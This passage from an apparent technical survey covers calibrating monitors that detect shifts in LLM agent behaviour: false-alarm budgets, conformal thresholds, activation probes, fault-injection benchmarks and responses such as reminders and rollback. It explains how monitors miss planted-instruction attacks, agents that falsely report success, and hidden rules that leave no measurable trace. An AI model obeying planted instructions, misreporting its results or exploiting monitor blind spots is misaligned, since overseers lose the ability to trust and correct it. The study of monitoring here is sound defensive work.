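An operator with few past episodes of one task might want to borrow a baseline from another task. The best evidence on whether this works comes from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 345,667 episodes and analysed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. For each episode they calculated 318 features, such as how often planning follows reasoning or how often the agent writes "we". They then removed the average effect of the task and of the harness, the software in which a model runs.

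Of the 318 features, 179 were stable for the same model on the same kind of task. Of those, 118 also carried over between tasks, and 79 of the 118 also distinguished one model from another. A baseline borrowed from another task can therefore rely on only the 118 that carried over, little more than a third of the total. Even that share is generous, because an average correlation of just 0.3 between tasks was enough for a feature to count as carrying over.

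The results also concern averages over several episodes, whereas a monitor has to judge a single episode. Among the 31 action features that passed all the tests, differences between models accounted for at most 36% of the remaining variation. Most of that variation was between episodes of the same model, so it is not unusual for a single episode to differ from the agent's average. Some of this variation may be measurement error, because a language model labelled the actions and its agreement with a human was low (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

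### Allowing for the phases of a task

Normal scores also change within an episode. Suppose a score averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1 while the repository agent deletes code, and 6 with a standard deviation of 2 while it writes documentation. A score of 7 is extreme in the first phase and ordinary in the second. A single threshold of 12, which suits the documentation, would miss it during the deletion. The operator can instead standardise each score for its phase:

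z = ( score − average for the phase ) / standard deviation for the phase

The score of 7 becomes 5 during the deletion and 0.5 during the documentation, so one threshold on z works for both.

It is harder to tell which phase the agent is in. *ReAP* (2026), a study of robots, compares thresholds that vary by step number, by the share of the episode completed, and by stage, with the number of stages fixed. Step numbers are a poor guide if one agent needs 80 steps for a job and another needs 200. The share completed is unknown while an agent is still working. It is safer to identify an agent's phase from events that software can check, such as the list of unused functions becoming empty. The agent's own statement is not reliable enough, because an agent that has stopped testing could say it has moved on to the documentation.

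A monitor also needs to recognise when the task is complete. In one episode from *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), an agent had to turn up a computer's volume. It finished at step 4 but carried on with plausible checks. No single check was alarming, but the monitor added up the small departures from what the task required and intervened at step 6.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that operators should learn the normal course of an episode from the task itself. Ten of their features measure how much an activity's share changes between the first and last third of an episode, and none passed all three tests. This may be partly because a difference between two noisy shares is hard to measure.

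The phase averages and the threshold should come from different episodes, because a score looks less unusual against an average it helped set. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another robotics study, uses 30% of its normal runs for the averages and 70% for the threshold.

### What one false alarm counts against

False alarms accumulate when a monitor checks every step, as they did with Li's repeated z-test. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how quickly this happens. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

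1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40.1%.

| Independent checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The results of real checks depend on each other. If an episode has ten checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% when all ten always give the same result and 50% when no two ever raise a false alarm in the same episode. An operator therefore can't use the rate per step alone to estimate how many episodes the monitor will interrupt, however many steps the test includes.

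The operator has to calibrate on the whole unit of work that an alarm disrupts. For most agents this is the episode, but if software retries a failed task up to ten times and a person reviews all the attempts together, it is the whole set of attempts. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Calibrating on separate time windows gave an average rate of 9.8% on machines that ran until they failed, while calibrating on whole histories kept every version of the monitor below 5%.

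*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors image generators, compares two ways to control the false alarm rate over a whole run. The Bonferroni method divides the allowed rate among the steps. With a 5% limit over 300 steps, each step is allowed a false alarm rate of 1 in 6,000, and setting such a threshold from data requires at least 5,999 normal episodes. The other method sets one threshold from the peak score of each normal episode, as Dubey did. This takes far fewer episodes and works for a CUSUM as well as for a raw score.

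### How many normal episodes are enough

Conformal calibration turns a set of normal peaks into a threshold without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. If an operator has 19 normal episodes, the threshold can be set at their highest peak. When a new normal episode comes from the same source as those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new one has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding the threshold. With 99 episodes, the operator can use the fifth-highest peak, because the new episode has a 5% chance of ranking among the top five of 100.

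*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) explains that only whole episodes have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way. The guarantee weakens when the environment or equipment changes after calibration.

Schirmer and colleagues' online monitor, the single-threshold rule that competed well with e-processes on maths problems, uses a version of this method called conformal risk control. If the threshold would flag F of the n normal episodes, the operator may use it as long as

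( F + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ budget

A false-alarm budget of 5% requires n = 19 even when F = 0. This keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. But the operator has only one sample, and with 19 episodes there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true rate exceeds 5%.

Gao asks for more, namely 95% confidence that this particular threshold keeps the rate within 5%. The required number of episodes follows in four steps:

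1. Let c be the score that exactly 5% of normal episodes exceed. The operator doesn't know c.
2. The operator sets the threshold at the highest peak among m independent normal episodes. Its true false-alarm rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below c.
3. That happens only if all m peaks are below c. Each is below c with probability 0.95, so the probability for all of them is 0.95ᵐ.
4. To keep this probability at or below 5%, m must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 episodes.

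The same calculation gives the minimum for other budgets:

| False-alarm budget | Episodes to meet it on average | Episodes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of episodes, the threshold has to be the highest normal peak, which may be too high to detect much. More episodes allow a lower threshold. With 100, Gao could use the second-highest peak for a budget of 5% and the fifth-highest for 10%.

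The episodes must be independent. A thousand steps from ten episodes count as only ten samples, and fifty attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks. If an operator has too few independent episodes, Gao's procedure sets no threshold. The monitor then raises no alarms, which the operator could easily mistake for a perfect false-alarm record.

Calibrating the threshold controls false alarms even if the score is bad, so it doesn't guarantee good detection. All the thresholds that Schirmer and colleagues calibrated with conformal risk control met their false-alarm targets, but detection rates varied. Their monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset when it used a verifier trained to spot harmful text token by token. It caught fewer than 80% in another dataset when it used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. On maths problems, replacing the trained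 verifier with the model's own token probabilities reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about half, at a false-alarm target of 30%.

The same method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms if the operator has enough bad episodes to calibrate on. But one threshold can't guarantee both limits, and setting a low limit on misses led to many false alarms in these experiments.

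### Why the threshold should stay fixed

It is tempting to let software adjust the threshold whenever the monitor raises too many or too few alarms. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule for this:

new threshold = old threshold + η · ( alarm − α )

Here "alarm" is 1 if the monitor has just raised one and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η determines how fast the threshold moves. Each alarm raises the threshold and each step without one lowers it a little, which keeps the long-run alarm rate at α even if the agent's behaviour has changed permanently.

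With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a lasting shift that raises the score by 2 causes about 2/0.1 = 20 extra alarms in total. The alarm rate then returns to its usual 5%, with the threshold now 2 higher. That burst may be enough if someone responds to it. Gradual drift is worse. If the score rises by 0.001 per step, the alarm rate goes from 5% to 6% and stays there however far the score eventually moves, so the false-alarm record looks almost perfect throughout.

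An operator should therefore change the threshold only after checking new episodes, or when the model, tools or tasks change.

### Gao's audit of locked thresholds

Gao tested whether monitors with a high AUROC still work at a threshold fixed in advance. The main test used AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B. Each monitor scored the agent just after the agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction, to predict whether the agent would follow it.

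Gao counted results by case, and each case had ten attempts. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. Gao set the thresholds on 100 cases with safe attempts. The test had 75 cases with a safe attempt and 38 with an unsafe one, including 31 cases that had both.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
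|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.786 | 2 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Activation at the last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Text and last-token activation | 0.799 | 1 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Average activation over the request | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.922, was the worst at raising alarms. A few safe attempts scored so high that the threshold ended up above the score of every unsafe attempt, as in the invented example with an AUROC of 0.90. The 0.922 is not directly comparable with the other figures, because Gao calculated it over single attempts and the others over cases.

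The other three monitors had enough calibration cases, but their 10% thresholds still produced false alarms in 18.7–20.0% of test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% would have had a probability of 0.17%. The test used different user tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the thresholds. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack, where all the correct detections also occurred. A monitor can therefore stay within an overall false-alarm budget while its rate for one group of users is much higher.

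These results are weaker evidence about ordinary deployments, because few operators run each task ten times. Gao also got only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, short of the 40 he had required. When Gao recalibrated for one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 36% of just 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting.

On ST-WebAgentBench, where agents work in a web browser, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. Gao had 23 independent normal tasks for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, so the procedure set no threshold.

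The other two tests covered single requests. One monitor recognised high-stakes situations and the other predicted refusals. With text and activations combined, they had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting. Both stayed within the false-alarm budget but missed Gao's goal of 80% detection.

Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can lead to the wrong one, because AUROC can fall while detection at low false-alarm rates improves. In the refusal test, Gao trained a version specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse.

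### Whether activations add any information

Gao also gives an argument that activations contain nothing beyond the full input. A model with fixed weights calculates its activations A from everything it has read, O, so A = f(O). For anyone who knows O, the activations therefore add no information about what the agent will do next, Y:

I( Y; A | O ) = 0

Here, I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Any alarm rule that uses activations could also work from the text, by first running the model on it to compute them.

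The argument holds only for a text monitor with unlimited ability. A small text classifier trained on a few hundred episodes can't reproduce what the agent's model computes with billions of weights, but a probe can read the result because the model has already computed it. In Gao's tests, recording one layer added no measurable delay for single requests.

Probes helped in two of the four settings. Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% for high-stakes situations and from 61% to 72% for refusals, but brought no improvement on AgentDojo. The gains show that the probe is a useful shortcut, not that the model has a hidden intention that no reader of the text could find.

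The argument also requires the text monitor to have the complete input. If the monitor lacks the system prompt or the agent's private reasoning, the activations can contain information that the monitor's text does not.

### When real shifts are rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how often agents really shift. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 episodes and 10 contain a real shift. The monitor detects 70% of shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of acceptable episodes:

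true alarms = 10 × 0.70 = 7
false alarms = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only 7 of about 507 alarms (1.4%) are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the operator spends about 85 hours finding seven shifts and misses three others.

For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could raise only seven false alarms in 9,990 episodes, a rate of 0.07%. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 4,300 independent normal episodes. The threshold would also have to be much higher, so the monitor would probably detect fewer than seven of the shifts.

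The operator can also start from the number of alarms people have time to review. A team that can handle about 50 false alarms per 10,000 episodes has a budget of 0.5%, which requires at least 598 normal episodes.

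## Testing whether the monitor detects real shifts

An operator can set a threshold using only normal episodes, but testing what the monitor will catch requires episodes in which the agent's behaviour changed at a known step. Real episodes rarely come with that step marked, so researchers either create the change themselves or collect real failures and work out afterwards where each one started.

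### Inserting faults

A researcher who inserts a fault into an episode, as Dubey did, knows exactly when it starts, so the detection delay is easy to measure. But the detection rate for inserted faults may not match the rate for real ones.

*DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that trace errors in data systems to their cause, using both inserted and real faults. Three OpenAI models found the cause of 43%, 19% and 11% of the inserted faults. On ten real incidents, the same models succeeded in 70%, 45% and 10% of runs. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six. Almost all the real faults were mistakes in logic with no visible symptom, a type missing from the inserted set. Inserted faults may therefore help an operator choose between monitors, but they are a poor guide to how many real faults the chosen monitor will detect.

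An inserted fault can also leave traces that no real fault would. For example, if every inserted error message has the same wording, a monitor can score well by recognising that wording. *CatchBench* (2026) therefore runs a baseline that looks only for such traces, and treats the faults as flawed if this baseline can tell altered runs from clean ones. It also requires each fault to match a documented kind of agent failure, and has people check a sample. These conditions are hard to meet, and *CatchBench* rates the realism of one of its own fault sets as undetermined.

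For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had a language model write 12,536 entire episodes, including the tool results, so no agent ever ran. Every step is labelled. Some attacks fail because the agent refuses a planted instruction. Other episodes contain harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. A monitor for policy shifts should not raise an alarm in either case.

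A simple classifier that used only surface features caught 55% of the successful attacks, but its detection rate varied widely with how the agent behaved. It caught 88% of attacks in which the agent obeyed until the end, 23% of those in which the agent carried on with its task and took one harmful action later, and 8% of those in which the agent obeyed briefly and then recovered. It also flagged attacks the agent resisted almost twice as often as ordinary episodes.

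Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured a serious flaw in their own data. In four of the five subject areas, most of the invented users and companies appear in only one category of episode, so a monitor could learn to recognise names instead of behaviour. The episodes are also only 3 to 11 steps long, which gives a CUSUM little time to accumulate evidence.

### Altered copies of good runs

A researcher can also start from a recording of a good run and change it from some step onwards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built a dataset called TrajBench this way:

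1. They took 37,625 recordings of agents doing maths, reasoning, programming, web and simulated physical tasks, and kept the 34,436 whose reasoning passed a model's check.
2. In each one they chose a step, usually in the middle, and inserted a fault. This could be a flawed reason or a wrong tool call, a pointless loop, or a failure to stop when the task was finished or impossible.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the fault.
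4. The altered step became the label.

This produced 31,742 altered runs, each paired with its original. Human reviewers agreed with the labelled step in 94.5% of the 500 samples they checked. Both runs in a pair have the same task and opening, so a monitor can't tell them apart by recognising a difficult task.

But the monitor might detect the change of author instead of the fault, because a different model writes the ending of each altered run. A good control would be a third copy in which that same model rewrites the ending without adding a fault. If the monitor raises an alarm on that copy too, it is reacting to the rewriting. The method also leaves out cases where the agent recovers, because the model that writes the ending has to stay consistent with the fault, whereas a real agent may notice its mistake and correct it.

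Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, also called TrajAD, to find the faults. Some models had scored about 71.5% on a simpler measure of localisation, often by guessing the right step without identifying the error. The final measure therefore also required the model to describe the error in words close to those of the correct description. By that measure, TrajAD located 53.75% of the faults, and the best model without special training located 9%. When Liu and colleagues trained TrajAD without the simulated physical tasks and then tested it on them, detection hardly changed, but localisation fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

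Half the runs in TrajBench contain a fault, so TrajAD's precision of 83% would be far lower in a deployment where faults are rare.

### Labelling real failures

Testing on real failures avoids the problem of realism, but someone has to decide when each failure began. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. A language model drafted the labels, and two people independently checked every run. They agreed well (kappa 0.78–0.94 for the main labels), although starting from the same draft probably raised their agreement.

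The researchers marked up to three moments in each run. In the median run, the agent made the decisive error at step 7, passed the point after which it never recovered at about step 12, and showed the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and the first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23. An alarm at step 10 of that run would be eight steps late counted from the error, but 13 steps early counted from the first visible sign. A reported delay therefore means little unless the researchers say which moment they counted from.

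A monitor of the agent's behaviour would have had nothing to detect at step 2, because the agent acted just as it would have in the right folder.

Zhao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each was already past recovery. It detected 18% of the unrecoverable cases when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but they rarely came before the agent had passed the point of no recovery.

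*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of 95 multi-agent failures, also found that faults enter early. In the 88 runs from the Who&When benchmark, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. That leaves about six steps of normal behaviour to compare against in a 33-step run, typical of the benchmark's longer runs, and one or two in a nine-step run, typical of its shorter ones. In 13 of the 95 runs, the fault entered while the agents were still receiving the task, usually because a manager agent passed on a garbled or different version of it. A monitor that takes its baseline from the start of the episode would fail on most of these runs, so the monitor needs a baseline from other episodes.

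A language model made these labels, and the researchers had no second human opinion on them, but they did compare them with Who&When's human labels for the decisive mistake. The two coincided in 40 of the 88 runs, and the model's label was earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some of this difference is legitimate, because the model was labelling the step where the error entered and the humans were labelling the step whose correction would have saved the run.

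Failure labels can also name an agent that did not cause the failure. In 26 of the 58 longer Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the label names an agent other than the one that crashed. A monitor tested on these runs can lose points for not detecting a change in an agent that did not cause the failure.

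### Failures without a labelled onset

Natural failures without step labels can show whether alarms occur in episodes that end badly. They can't be used to measure delay or localisation, and they cover only what happened to go wrong, but they are an essential check. Dubey's monitor did well on many inserted faults but ranked natural failures at or below chance. Gao's activation monitor for AgentDojo had a high AUROC but caught no unsafe case at its 5% setting.

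A run's outcome is also an imperfect label for whether a shift occurred. In 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent made at least one error and recovered. If the test used only the outcome, an alarm during such an error would count as false, even if the agent had gone off course for ten steps.

Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared how well a small trained classifier and language-model judges detect these false reports. When each could flag 10% of the episodes, the classifier caught 72% of the false reports and the best judge caught 13%. The 10% limit covers correct flags as well as false alarms, so it is not a false-alarm budget. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, which implies that about 7% of the episodes contained a false report and that the classifier flagged about 5% of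 the others.

### What to report besides AUROC

Suppose two monitors score the same five invented episodes. Their peak scores are identical. Each raises an alarm when its score reaches 5 and at that point estimates when the shift began.

| Episode | True onset | Peak score | Monitor A: alarm (estimated onset) | Monitor B: alarm (estimated onset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9 | 64 (61) | 90 (85) |
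| 2 | 80 | 8 | 86 (79) | 50 (45) |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | None | None |
| 4 | No shift | 4 | None | None |
| 5 | No shift | 2 | None | None |

Both monitors have an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83, because the shifted episode has the higher peak in five of the six possible pairs of one shifted and one acceptable episode. Neither raises an alarm in an acceptable episode. Both would also have a detection rate of two in three if a test counted any alarm in a shifted episode as a detection.

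Monitor B's alarm in episode 2 came 30 steps before the shift, so it could not have been a response to it. Counting that alarm as false separates the two monitors:

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts detected, with no false alarms in acceptable episodes | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Alarms before the onset | 0 | 1 |
| Mean delay in detected episodes | 5 steps | 30 steps |
| Mean error in the estimated onset | 1 step | 25 steps |

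The delay covers only the shifts that the monitor detected, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones can have a shorter delay. The measure in *StepShield* has the same problem. It is the share of detected episodes in which the alarm came within a set number of steps after the agent went wrong. With a limit of ten steps, monitor A would score 100% and monitor B 0%. In *StepShield*'s tests, two kinds of monitor differed fourfold on this measure, but the difference did not show up in accuracy, detection rate or F1, which combines precision with the detection rate.

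The right localisation measure depends on how the operator will use the answer. The exact step matters for deciding how far to roll back. If the shift is temporary, the operator also needs to know when it ended, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain compare the true set of bad steps S with the predicted set Ŝ:

overlap = |S ∩ Ŝ| / |S ∪ Ŝ|

If the agent misbehaved in steps 5 to 8 and the monitor flags steps 6 to 9, the two ranges share three of the five steps they cover together, so the overlap is 0.6.

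### Baselines that ignore the agent's behaviour

A monitor can also score well on some tests without detecting anything. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It failed one task once and the other nine times. A monitor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. It cannot distinguish failed attempts from successful ones within either task, because all ten attempts get the same score.

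The same thing happens on a large scale. The researchers split the pooled AUROC, calculated over all runs together, into two parts:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_across

A_within compares failed and successful attempts by the same model at the same task, A_across compares all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs in A_within. In the datasets studied, w was below 0.07%. Even if a monitor went from guessing to perfectly separating failures from successes within every task, the within-task pairs would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled figure.

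On 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, the score based only on failure rates had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. A predictor that read the run had a within-task AUROC of 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, a similar predictor stayed at chance for all twenty turns. Dubey's released monitor reached a within-task AUROC of 0.55–0.57 on these runs, but only late in the run.

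Activation probes did no better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained them on two open-weight models and, on one of the models, compared them with a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far. After one, three, five and ten turns, the baseline's pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's. Within a task, both were close to chance. The probes could predict the length of the run and the name of the repository from the activations almost perfectly, which explains how a probe can score well in a pooled test. There may still have been a weak signal within tasks, because the test on that model could rule out only a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more.

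These results are about predicting failure early in a run, so they do not show that a monitor would miss an agent that abandons its task at step 200. But a test that uses episodes labelled only as successes or failures should compare attempts at the same task. Otherwise, the result may mostly reflect which tasks are hard.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on the agent used to test it. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Other differences between the models may have contributed to this gap, but a monitor developed on a small, cheap agent could easily fail on the one the operator deploys.

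Some tests also leak information from the future. Researchers often evaluate a monitor after a set fraction of each run, such as 25%, but nobody knows where that point is until the run has ended. One published method had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn, with about as much of the run available. The run's final length, which the position of the 25% mark reveals, had an AUROC of 0.61 on its own.

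Tests of whether a method can locate a failure have a similar weakness. In most failures studied in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a customer-service agent gave up, and the labels placed the failure at that step. On the retail tasks, a rule that always picks the last step was right 96% of the time, while a method that used activations was right 12%. The researchers then replayed 596 failures to find the action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 11% had such an action, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that uses only a step's position.

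In the same study, when the researchers changed the model that played the customer, the AUROC of a text-based monitor fell from 0.81 to 0.55, while that of an activation-based monitor stayed at about 0.8. An operator who tests with simulated users should therefore try more than one model in that role.

### Changes that no test on the score can detect

Some changes remain invisible however good the test is. Suppose that, given all the earlier scores, the next score has the same distribution after the shift as before it. Every likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a CUSUM never leaves zero. A cleverer rule would not help. Any alarm rule depends only on the scores (and perhaps some random choices of its own), and the scores are just as probable with the shift as without it, so

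P( alarm | shift ) = P( alarm | no shift )

With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the monitor will raise an alarm in 5% of the shifted episodes, and its AUROC is 0.5.

If the two distributions differ slightly, detection can improve only slightly:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over the whole sequence. If each step after the shift is independent and adds 0.001 to the KL, then 20 steps give a KL of 0.02 and a TV of at most 0.1. With a 5% false-alarm budget, no rule can detect more than 15% of such shifts. After 200 steps, the limit is about 37%. The shift from 5% to 40% risky calls added 0.56 per step, several hundred times as much.

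The limit applies to the whole sequence of scores, so a shift may be detectable even if the average stays the same. For example, if an agent makes risky calls in 5% of steps before and after a shift, but the calls start to come in bursts, a test that measures the gaps between them could detect the change.

A test result describes the monitor's score rather than the agent. For example, one of the failures in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* is a wrong number in the right format. Telemetry can't distinguish it from a correct number, but a program that compares it with an independent source can. When a monitor misses a known shift, its builder should compare the scores from before and after the onset. If they look the same, the monitor needs a different score, because adjusting the threshold or the alarm rule will not help.

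In the extreme case, an agent changes but behaves the same in every respect the monitor measures. The operator then needs other evidence, such as an independent check of the agent's results or a record the monitor doesn't read, like a compaction summary that has lost a rule. An operator who runs the model could also examine its activations.

Even a complete record of the episode, including the agent's activations, may contain no recognisable trace of its hidden rule until someone adds the RELEASE file to the repository. If there is no trace, evidence about what the agent would do must come from outside the episode, for instance from its training data, a study of its weights, or controlled tests that put copies of the agent in other situations.

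## What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm shows that a score has changed, but usually not why. The operator has to choose a response before knowing the cause, and each response works only for some causes. The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of the resources they require.

| Response | What it assumes about the cause | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log it and wait | The agent may correct itself before it does lasting damage | Almost nothing |
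| Ask a stronger model to review | The problem is recognisable from the record | A model call and a short pause |
| Remind the agent of its instructions | The agent lost or neglected an instruction and will follow it if repeated | Distraction, or refusal of legitimate work |
| Roll back to an earlier step | The cause came after that step, and software can undo what followed | Good work lost, and a retry that may fail |
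| Constrain the activations | The change lies along a known direction | Altered output when the agent has a good reason to sound different |
| Require human approval | A person can recognise a bad action | Minutes of attention while the agent waits |
| Stop | Carrying on is worse than leaving the task unfinished | The rest of the task |

### Waiting, or asking a stronger model

Agents often correct their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors made by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar at step 4, noticed the mistake at step 5, and resumed the search at step 8.

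Agents probably recover from policy shifts less often than from errors, because a shift lasts by definition. Waiting after an alarm is still reasonable while the agent's next actions are easy to undo. An operator can set a low threshold for logging and a higher one for intervening, so that the score has time to fall before anyone intervenes.

A stronger model can check whether the agent had a good reason to change. Such judges made many mistakes in earlier tests, but one that reviews an action before it runs can also prevent harm. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office of an online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. The study then compared five continuations of the run after the replacement with five after the original action.

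On 62 runs heading for failure, the five supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. On 25 runs heading for success, they intervened in one to eight of them without lowering the success rate. False alarms may have done so little harm because the supervisor changed only one action and the agent carried on with its own plan.

A model that explains failures well may still be a poor live supervisor. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections added 45 points when it had seen the whole failed run, but only 31 when it had to act during the run. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did about as well as the best supervisor. An operator should therefore test supervisors on live episodes.

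### Reminders and their limits

When an agent has lost a rule, reminding it of the rule is appropriate. In the compaction experiments, restoring the rule eliminated violations in some settings and only reduced them in others.

DART, the activation monitor that identifies the text behind an alarm, uses reminders against attacks. Its warning quotes the suspect text and tells the agent "Do not carry out that step or the wider task". Wang and colleagues measured the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six models:

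| Benchmark | Without DART | With DART |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AgentRisk | 84% | 25% |
| ASEval | 97% | 52% |

DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so the attacks that still succeeded there did so because the model complied despite the reminder. The reminder stopped every attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B, but about half still succeeded on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. On ASEval, DART missed about a quarter of the attacks, which could account for almost half of those that still succeeded.

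An attack counted as successful if the agent's final response was not a refusal. This measure favours a reminder that tells the agent to refuse, and it doesn't show whether the agent had already done something harmful. With the reminder, the agent also refused more often in harmless conversations on MT-AgentRisk, where the share without a refusal dropped from 93% to 85%. The share stayed at 97% on ASEval, which had no false alarms.

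A reminder can also backfire. On one test of data theft, it raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model reads the quoted attack as a fresh instruction and follows it. They therefore compared other responses on runs that DART had flagged in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. These are unweighted averages over the six models, each with 21 to 42 runs:

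| Response | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Reminder | 12% | 50% |
| Withhold the suspect text | 4% | 33% |
| Stop | 0% | 13% |

Withholding the text worked on every model, including those where the reminder backfired, but it sometimes removed information the agent needed. An operator can find out which response suits a model by trying both on known attacks before deployment.

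### Rolling back

A rollback returns the agent's context, and ideally its files and other surroundings, to an earlier step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested it on 55 failed episodes, repeating each repair three times. Dubey's software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and ran it again, either with no new message or with one of several hints:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
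|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, including values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

A second attempt fixes 16% of cases by luck. Of the five kinds of repair tested, only the one that fixed 45% did clearly better than this after correction for multiple tests. Giving the agent more information didn't help, even though 26 of the 55 detailed findings contained the correct total.

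Over all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%, and the repair broke no correct run. But the alarms came from Dubey's fixed rules, not the behaviour monitor. Those rules flagged no correct run, so the result doesn't show what happens when a monitor rolls one back.

In a separate test, Dubey used alarms from the behaviour monitor in 25 live episodes with five kinds of inserted failure. A retry fixed four of the five cases of goal drift and none of the other failures. Retrying doesn't help when a tool is broken because the agent fetches the same bad result again. The useful response to loops was to end the episode, at step 10 instead of step 30.

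The choice of step matters too. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of each failed run, the gain fell from 45 points to 28. A rollback generally has to reach a point before the cause. If compaction removed a rule at step 100, returning to step 150 restores a context that still lacks it. Rollback also can't undo some consequences, such as a sent email.

### When an accurate monitor lowers success

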